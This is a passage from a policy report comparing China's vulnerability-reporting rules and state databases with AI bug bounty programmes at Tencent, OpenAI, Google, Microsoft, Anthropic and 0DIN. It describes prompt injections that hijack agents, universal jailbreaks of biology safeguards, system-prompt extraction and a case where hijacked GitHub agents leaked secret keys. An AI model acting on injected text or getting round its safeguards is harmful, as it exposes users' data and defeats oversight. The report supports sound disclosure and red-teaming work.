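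The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures, in force since 1 November 2025, cover harm that has already happened. Most companies must report a serious incident, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information, to their provincial cyberspace office within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour.

A white hat's report usually describes something an attacker could do, so it isn't an incident by itself. But while investigating, the company may find that criminals have used the flaw. If Tencent's logs showed that criminals had copied the conversations of two million Yuanbao users, the four-hour limit would apply at once. The threshold for that limit is much higher than Tencent's bounty threshold for a high-risk data leak, which is normally 10,000 affected records.

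The amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. A new Article 20 on AI commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical standards and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it gives companies no new duty to report flaws in models. The higher penalties matter more to a response centre. An operator that neglects its security duties, including the prompt handling of vulnerabilities, can now be fined up to ten million yuan if the consequences are especially serious. The amendments do not clarify which AI failures count as flaws.

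### The three state databases

China has three main state vulnerability databases, with similar names and different operators:

| Database | Operator | How flaws arrive |
|---|---|---|
| NVDB | Industry ministry (MIIT) | Compulsory filings by product providers; other reports |
| CNVD | CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response centre | Voluntary reports; partner platforms; data from NVDB |
| CNNVD | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Centre | Voluntary reports; companies with annual quotas |

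NVDB receives the two-day filings and must share them with CNCERT/CC and with a notification centre under the Ministry of Public Security. NVDB doesn't publish a catalogue of the flaws. CNVD is closer to a public catalogue, and Cary and Del Rosso found that it also takes data from Butian and Vulbox, so a white hat who reports a flaw through one of those platforms may be supplying a state database without contacting it.

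Cary and Del Rosso, like many other researchers, identify the evaluation centre that runs CNNVD as a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Private companies that join CNNVD as support units must meet quotas. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical.

CNNVD launched a separate database for AI flaws, the National AI Security Vulnerability Database (AIVD), in April 2026, according to Venustech, a Chinese security company in AIVD's first group of support units. Chongqing Daily confirms that a conference in Chongqing on 22 September published the list of these units. Venustech describes its work as submitting, checking and assessing AI flaws and helping with emergencies. It doesn't say whether AIVD accepts jailbreaks, so the legal question remains unsettled.

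The launch came as AI software was adding to CNNVD's work. On 2 April CNNVD issued a bulletin on a surge of AI-related flaws over ten days in late March. Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026) links this to official concern about OpenClaw, an open-source agent. CNNVD also lists both of the DeepSeek flaws described earlier, but neither these entries nor the flaws' CVE numbers show that DeepSeek accepted the reports or that anyone in China filed them.

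In 2023 NVDB had five databases, covering general network products, industrial control systems, connected vehicles, mobile apps and Chinese-made technology for government use. CNVD also sorted some of the flaws it listed by industry. Neither had a category for AI then, and it is unclear whether either has added one since. But NVDB does deal with AI products. In July 2026 it warned that some versions of Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic, could send users' region and identity data to remote servers without consent. Global Times' *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool* reported that NVDB called this a backdoor. The warning concerned the program around the model rather than the model's output.

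### The dispute over intelligence use

China's stated purpose is defensive. Officials said the 2021 rules were meant to standardise how flaws are discovered, reported, repaired and published, and to prevent security risks. The claim has substance, since the rules require providers to repair flaws and warn users, and one of NVDB's component databases has a team that helps app developers with repairs. A government that hears about a flaw early can also warn hospitals or power companies that use the product.

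Several American researchers argue that the same system supplies China's hackers with flaws. Cary and Del Rosso use public documents to trace one route. A provider reports a flaw to NVDB, which must share it with CNCERT/CC. That centre runs CNVD, which distributes data to a group of partner organisations. The partners include the Beijing office of the state security bureau that runs CNNVD, and a company that has worked for the Chinese military. Cary and Del Rosso link that company to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem.

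The rules don't openly order anyone to report to the intelligence services. Cary told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the arrangement was like requiring Americans to report flaws to CISA, a civilian cybersecurity agency, and then making the CIA and NSA partners in its database.

The documents are good evidence that state security could see at least some of the flaws, but weaker evidence of what it does with them. The most direct evidence of use concerns CNNVD and predates the rules. In *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, Moriuchi and Ladd (2017) compared CNNVD's publication dates with those of the American national database. CNNVD was usually faster, but it was unusually slow to publish some serious flaws, including ones that Chinese hackers were using. They concluded that state security had probably held these back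 while it considered using them. Their employer, Recorded Future, reported in 2018 that China had altered the public data.

Evidence from after September 2021 is less direct. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and called this a "likely" result of the new rules. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. They found that CNVD published only ten flaws in industrial control systems in 2022, compared with a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020. At least one foreign manufacturer told them it reported flaws in its products to the ministry but received no reports of flaws that others had found in them.

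*China vulnerabilities as a strategic resource* (2024), by the French security company Intrinsec, likewise interprets the fall in CNVD submissions and the obscured data at CNNVD as signs of strategic use. But some of the fall could be because CNVD is waiting for repairs before it publishes, or because researchers now report to NVDB instead, so a missing public entry doesn't show that an intelligence officer knows about the flaw.

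Cary and Del Rosso also estimate that CNNVD's 151 support companies give state security at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. They calculated these minimums from the quotas, not actual submissions. Companies join the scheme voluntarily, for status and business, so the figures would be much the same without the 2021 rules.

In Duan and Xie's table, the two-day reporting duty applies to product providers, and individuals are only encouraged to report. Encouragement can still be effective, since CNNVD offers money, certificates and an advantage in winning government contracts. Some accounts make the rules look broader than they are. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a chapter by a commission that advises the US Congress, describes companies and researchers as having to submit every flaw they discover, and Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* also describes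 reporting all discovered flaws as compulsory.

These cases and figures all come from conventional software, not AI models. No public case shows state security using a prompt injection or jailbreak that somebody had reported to a Chinese company.

The intelligence value of such reports would also vary. A jailbreak of Yuanbao would be of little use to a spy, who could look for one as easily as a white hat. A flaw in Yuanbao's servers would give access to Tencent, a Chinese company that the authorities can already compel to cooperate. Tencent also aims to repair serious server flaws within 24 hours, before the two-day limit has passed. A flaw in vLLM would be far more useful, because companies worldwide run it on their own machines and may take weeks to update it.

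Chinese AI companies already know of many flaws in widely used software. Z.ai, the Zhipu brand, keeps a public ledger of 2,436 flaws in other developers' software, including Linux and Apple's Safari browser, but has published details of only 53. Five of the six entries listed as latest have CNNVD numbers. CNNVD also numbers flaws that are already public elsewhere, so this doesn't show that Z.ai gave those five to state security first. Cary and Del Rosso could trace every CNNVD entry to another public source. The 2,383 unpublished flaws are more sensitive, and the ledger doesn't show whether anyone besides Z.ai and the affected developers has the details.

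## Comparison with Western AI bug bounties

Tencent does not pay for ordinary jailbreaks, which is common practice. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have also kept jailbreaks out of their public bounties. The larger difference is in what some Western companies offer besides those bounties. OpenAI, for example, refuses ordinary jailbreaks in its two public programmes but will pay an invited tester $50,000 for a jailbreak that defeats its biology safeguards.

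### Standing security bounties

OpenAI runs its security bounty on Bugcrowd, an American platform. A version of its rules from no later than November 2025 still made an exception for reports about prompts and responses that had a verifiable security impact. Tencent's clause on prompts and responses has no such exception. OpenAI also gave examples of reports it would refuse, such as those about getting a model to write malicious code or make up answers about secrets. It asked people to send these through a separate form, which offers no reward.

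The same OpenAI rules help testers tell an intended feature from a flaw, which was also at issue in the dispute over DeepSeek's "run-html" domain. A tester who runs Python code in ChatGPT's sandbox, a sealed-off environment, could easily think they had broken into a server. OpenAI says the feature is intended and explains how to recognise the sandbox, for example by the 2016 version of its operating system kernel. A tester who sees something different may have found a real flaw. A similar short note from DeepSeek could have settled whether its domain was working as designed.

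OpenAI offered $200 to $6,500 for most flaws, with a maximum of $20,000. DIGIT, a technology news site, later reported a maximum of $100,000. Shortly after the program launched in April 2023, Fortune (2023) reported an average payment of $1,287.50, but one payment of $6,500 had raised the average, and most finders received $200 to $300.

Microsoft has a separate bounty for its Copilot assistant. Under its November 2024 terms, Microsoft paid for flaws that let an attacker manipulate a model's answers, tamper with the model itself, or infer private information from its answers. It excluded injections that affect only the attacker, wrong or offensive answers, and reported leaks of system prompts that the model had made up. The attack on the email assistant described earlier would therefore have been eligible, because someone other than the attacker loses mail.

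Microsoft also asked for the conversation ID, which a tester could get by typing "/id" into the chat. This probably helps with faults that don't repeat, since reviewers may be able to look up the conversation instead of recreating it. Tencent asks for screenshots and test steps, which are more useful for a website than for a chatbot.

Google's public criteria date from 2023, and we have not read its current reward rules for AI. Under the 2023 criteria, Google accepted prompt injections into a tool if people used the tool's response to make decisions that directly affected the victim. This would probably cover the earlier example, in which hidden text on a web page makes an assistant give its user the wrong bank account number. It is unclear whether Tencent's rules cover that case. Google also accepted the theft of a confidential model's exact weights, and the recovery of training data if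 the data was sensitive and not already public.

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* covers the first year, which began in October 2023. Google received over 140 reports about generative AI and paid more than $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounties. The payments average about $360 per report, or about $2,100 if Google paid only for reports that led to changes.

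Google gave three reasons for refusing jailbreak reports. Jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, duplicates are hard to identify, and a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks. All three reasons apply equally well to Yuanbao. Google also admitted that jailbreaks do real harm and that researchers kept asking it to accept reports of them. It planned to give selected researchers grants to study them.

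Its reviewers had trouble reproducing reported attacks, as Tencent's reviewers must also have. When an attack failed, they couldn't tell whether the report was wrong, they had made a mistake, or the attack worked only about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, the earlier injection example would require 299 attempts instead of 29.

We have not read Anthropic's or Meta's bounty policies, so our evidence on both is second-hand. In a study of AI vendors, Piao and colleagues counted both among nine companies that actively support reports of AI flaws. They quote Anthropic as seeking reports on the safety of its Claude models, and Meta as excluding problems that nobody can reproduce consistently.

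### OpenAI's bounty for safety problems

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI opened a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for risks that may not count as security flaws. Staff from the safety and security programmes sort the reports and can move them between the two. A white hat could reasonably call the email attack either a security flaw or misuse of an AI product, and under this arrangement doesn't lose the reward by choosing the wrong form.

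OpenAI accepts four main kinds of report about agents and accounts:

- An attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information.
- One of OpenAI's agents performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale.
- An agent does something else that could plausibly cause material harm.
- A user gets around the controls on accounts, for example by evading a ban or defeating the checks against automated use.

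It also accepts reports of answers that reveal proprietary information about how its models reason. According to SecurityWeek, the programme covers products such as the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex, and pays up to $7,500 for serious problems that testers can reproduce consistently.

OpenAI considers an attack that hijacks an agent consistent only if it works at least half the time. Tencent sets no minimum success rate. OpenAI's threshold makes reports quick to check, because an attack that works half the time has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

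Measuring the success rate is harder. If reviewers make ten attempts and require five successes, an injection that works one time in ten will almost never pass, but one that works exactly half the time will still fail 38 per cent of the time. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify the number of attempts. The threshold also excludes some dangerous attacks, such as an injection that works one time in ten but is sent to many people.

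Ordinary jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI won't pay for getting a model to use rude language or give information that anyone could find with a search engine. It may make an exception when a flaw directly harms users and OpenAI could take a specific step to fix it. For example, a single setting that switches off a chatbot's safety filter might qualify, but a prompt that uses a made-up story to get one bad answer probably wouldn't.

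### Invited bounties for jailbreaks

The large rewards for jailbreaks come from separate programmes that require an application. These programmes reward universal jailbreaks, in which a single prompt gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions.

Applications for OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) closed on 15 September 2025, and testing began the next day. Testers had to get the model to answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers, starting from a clean chat and without triggering OpenAI's moderation. The first person to do this with a single prompt would receive $25,000. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000.

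OpenAI repeated the offer in April 2026 with its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). The top reward was the same, but there were five questions instead of ten, and only the desktop version of Codex was in scope. Fewer questions can make the task considerably easier. If a prompt works on each question 80 per cent of the time, independently, it clears all ten questions in 11 per cent of runs and all five in 33 per cent. The five questions may have been harder, though.

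On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Only GPT-5.6 has been in scope since testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

This design avoids several of Google's objections. OpenAI chooses the questions, so reviewers don't have to argue over whether an answer is harmful enough. Under the earlier rules, a second universal jailbreak did not earn the full reward even if its wording was different, so OpenAI didn't need to decide whether it was a duplicate. A universal jailbreak also gives the company more to repair than a single bad answer does, because it is a sign that a whole layer of protection has failed.

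Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks in 2025. We have not found the terms that replaced this offer, so we don't know what the company would pay for one today. Piao and colleagues connect Anthropic's expanded bounty to the optimistic view that safeguards will improve with time and attention.

### The policies of 264 AI vendors

Piao and colleagues presented their study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They took 264 companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists for nine categories of AI. For each company, they looked for a disclosure policy on its website, on bounty platforms, through search engines and in security.txt files, where websites explain how to report flaws.

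The team found 168 documents and no reporting channel for the other 96 companies (36 per cent). Only 48 companies (18 per cent) mentioned AI risks. The team divided the AI passages in those 48 policies into 422 pieces and sorted them by subject. Two researchers independently sorted the same 100 pieces and agreed closely, scoring 0.816 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

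Policies excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations (where a model makes things up) at the highest rates. Eight of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks excluded them, and six of the seven that mentioned hallucinations excluded those. Harmful or insecure output had more exclusions (12), but ten policies accepted reports of it. Ten policies accepted reports of prompt injection, and four refused them.

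No vendor refused reports of flaws that gave access to other people's data or allowed unauthorised actions, which fits the earlier argument for sorting reports by damage instead of method of attack. The most common reason for refusing a report, given by eight vendors, was that it showed no real impact. Seven considered the behaviour expected, five were worried about reproducing it, and two believed they couldn't patch it.

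The study also compared the policies with public records of AI incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, but only about 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The real gap may be smaller, because these records rely heavily on the news media, which probably notice an offensive chatbot more often than a server that leaks data. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track these problems and share data with outside researchers, though they don't argue that bounties should cover all of them.

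The Chinese companies the paper names in its sample are Huawei and DeepSeek. It classes Huawei as "silent", meaning it had a channel for reports but no rules on AI flaws. This label doesn't mean a company refuses to fix such flaws. The coding company Cursor was also classed as silent, yet it had fixed an injection flaw that let attackers run code.

The paper doesn't give DeepSeek's class. If the researchers found the security email address that Stanford later saw on DeepSeek's website, they probably classed DeepSeek as "silent" too. If they missed it, they would have classed DeepSeek as "restrictive", which includes companies with no reporting channel. We have not read the full list of vendors, so we don't know whether it includes Tencent, Alibaba or any other Chinese company.

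Tencent's rules would fit best with those of the study's "integrationists", companies that add AI to an existing policy without much guidance. Piao and colleagues criticise some companies in this group for broad wording such as "issues related to model prompts and responses". Tencent's exclusion is worded almost identically, so this ambiguity is not unique to Chinese companies.

The study covers policies from August 2025 or earlier. It classed OpenAI as a "back channel" company, one that takes AI reports through a separate form without paying for them. This was fair at the time, but OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has since made it out of date.

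### Tencent beside the Western programmes

The table gives the date of each set of terms because some are old. Microsoft's terms need particular care because the company revised its AI bounty four times in the first 14 months, and Piao and colleagues found more AI-related updates at Microsoft than at any other vendor.

| Programme and date of terms | AI flaws in scope | Pay | Publication | Legal protection |
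|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, core products (2025–26) | System flaws; model output excluded | $30–5,000, plus bonuses | With permission, after repair | No promise in the Chinese standard or English policy |
| OpenAI security bounty (by November 2025) | Security flaws; output only with a verifiable security impact | Mostly $200–6,500; maximum later $100,000 | With permission; OpenAI aims for 90 days | Safe harbour, including for research on model behaviour |
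| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Hijacked agents, account abuse, leaked reasoning; ordinary jailbreaks excluded | Up to $7,500 | Security bounty's rules, with additions | Security bounty's rules, with additions |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks on biology; selected applicants only | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement | Unread |
| Google (2023–24) | Injections that harm a victim, data and model theft; jailbreaks excluded | Over $50,000 in total in the first year | After notice and time for repair | Unread |
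| Microsoft Copilot (November 2024) | Critical and important flaws that affect customers | $4,000–30,000 | Unread | Separate safe harbour policy |
| Anthropic | Model safety reports welcome; full scope unread | Up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks in 2025; current rates unread | Unread | Unread |
| Meta | AI flaws accepted, but not if they can't be reproduced consistently | Unread | Unread | Unread |

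Tencent publishes its own rates in dollars, so they can be compared with Microsoft's without an exchange rate. On 3 August 2026, Tencent offered $5,000 for a critical flaw in a core product and $600 for a high-risk one. Microsoft offered $12,000 to $30,000 for a critical flaw, depending on the quality of the report, or about two and a half to six times as much. For its next grade, "important", which is the closest match to Tencent's "high", Microsoft offered $4,000 to $12,000, or about seven to twenty times as much.

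Tencent's bonus narrows the gap in rewards for critical flaws. Under the Chinese rules, Tencent pays at least 42,870 yuan (about $6,100 at seven yuan to the dollar) for a high-quality report of a critical flaw in Yuanbao. This minimum is still about half of Microsoft's lowest reward for a critical flaw. But Tencent pays $100 for a medium flaw and $30 for a low one, while in November 2024 Microsoft paid nothing for flaws rated below "important".

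Grades with similar names may cover different problems, so comparing one attack across companies also helps. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty could pay up to $7,500 for a report of the attack on the email assistant. Tencent might reject the same report, or grade it like cross-site request forgery and pay $100.

Western companies don't always pay well, though. Researchers hijacked three AI agents that work with GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and showed that they could make the agents reveal secret keys. According to ThreatCluster, which appears to repost security news, Anthropic paid $100 for the flaw in its agent, even though it rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity. Google paid $1,337. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first said it couldn't reproduce the problem, then later paid $500. If these figures are right, Anthropic's payment for a critical flaw was no larger than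 Tencent's standard dollar reward for a medium one.

That case also weakens the contrast in secrecy, because none of the three companies published a security advisory or assigned a CVE number. Customers who relied on official notices would not have heard of the flaw.

The programs differ in their rules on publication. Google asks finders for reasonable notice before they publish and pays only if it has had time to fix the flaw, but it doesn't try to control what they disclose afterwards. It describes this as buying "bugs, not silence". Tencent requires finders to get permission to publish even after the flaw is fixed. OpenAI's security bounty also requires permission, but OpenAI aims to give it within 90 days of receiving the report. OpenAI doesn't promise to meet that target, but it gives finders a date on which to complain, which Tencent's terms don't.

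The invited programmes restrict disclosure more. Testers of OpenAI's biology safeguards sign a non-disclosure agreement, and those who break the safeguards may never be able to describe the result in public. It makes sense to keep secret a working method for getting dangerous biological information out of a chatbot, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing how many people have won the $50,000. Barton-Cooper, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complains from personal experience that such agreements suppress disclosure, and that AI companies judge the findings privately even though they have a reason to play them down.

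Legal protection is the clearest difference between Tencent and OpenAI. OpenAI promises safe harbour for research that follows its policy, including research on model behaviour, which it doesn't pay for. Barton-Cooper argues that people who test for harmful output may lack protection, because security policies often exclude jailbreaks and the tests violate the companies' terms of use. OpenAI's clause addresses that gap, but only at OpenAI. Google's prohibited-use policy has a narrower exception for scientific and educational work.

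Tencent would find it hard to copy OpenAI's clause in full because China's generative AI measures require Tencent to report illegal use. It could promise not to sue a white hat who tests Yuanbao for banned political text, but it couldn't promise to keep the white hat's report inside the company.

Chinese and Western rules are nearly the same on many other points. Tencent and Microsoft both reserve the final decision on a report, and both normally pay only the first person to report a flaw, though Microsoft may also pay a later reporter for new information. OpenAI promises a detailed explanation when it lowers a grade, and Tencent similarly promises reasons when it ignores a report. None of the standing bounties for Yuanbao, ChatGPT or Copilot pays for making the chatbot swear in a private chat.

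### 0DIN, an outside buyer

If every company refuses a jailbreak, its finder may still be able to sell it to 0DIN, a Mozilla-backed programme that buys flaws in other companies' models. It pays at least $500, rising to $2,500 for attacks that take several turns of conversation or extract the system prompt, $5,000 for attacks that steal data or misuse tools, and $15,000 for flaws such as those that let an attacker run code on a server.

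These rates are higher than Tencent's for comparable results. Extracting Yuanbao's hidden instructions would probably earn nothing from Tencent, and its dollar reward for even a high-risk flaw in a core product is only $600. But 0DIN rejects 82 per cent of submissions. If every accepted submission earned at least the minimum, the average payout would be at least $90 per submission.

0DIN also tests the attacks it has bought on models on the market, including Alibaba's Qwen. The July 2026 version of its *LLM Security Rankings* listed Qwen as the third easiest model family to jailbreak over the previous six months, after two versions of Meta's Llama 4 and before OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok. Across the 23 models tested, attacks succeeded 18.3 per cent of the time on average.

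A separate table of individual models has no Qwen model in its first five places. In fifth place is Grok 4.2, against which 465 of 1,385 attacks succeeded, or 34 per cent. If the table covered all the models in the ranking of families, no more than 34 per cent of attacks can have succeeded against the latest Qwen model tested. Qwen looks rather different in the two lists, perhaps because one covers six months and the other only recent tests.

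The results show how well Qwen withstands 0DIN's collection of attacks, which may include more attacks suited to some models than to others. 0DIN also benefits commercially from alarming results. The list is still useful to Alibaba because it shows that people outside the company are finding and selling ways around Qwen's safeguards, whether or not Alibaba's response centre wants reports of them.

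It is less clear whether someone in China could lawfully join them. China bans sharing unpublished product flaws abroad, except with the product's provider. Mozilla, which runs 0DIN, is American and doesn't provide Qwen, so selling a Qwen flaw to 0DIN falls outside that exception. Publishing the flaw first wouldn't easily avoid the ban, because the 2021 rules restrict publication too.

For 0DIN's more expensive categories, the answer is therefore probably no. A way to run code on a Qwen server, or to steal a user's documents through an injection, fits the usual Chinese definition of a vulnerability. 0DIN pays more for a flaw that works on models from several companies, but selling it is no safer, because the finder would be giving a foreign buyer information about every affected product.

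It is less clear whether the ban covers an ordinary jailbreak. The ban doesn't apply if getting a model to produce prohibited text isn't a vulnerability, but the authorities have not settled that question, and the finder would risk breaking the ban for as little as $500. Alibaba may also treat someone who tests its hosted chatbot as using the service for illegal purposes. Testing a downloaded copy of Qwen on a private computer avoids Alibaba's servers and logs, but the finder would still be sending the result abroad.

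0DIN might turn away a finder in China, but we have not read its legal terms or its rules on which countries' residents it can pay. Reporting a ChatGPT flaw to OpenAI is safer, although the report goes through Bugcrowd, which raises the same legal question as Alibaba's use of HackerOne.
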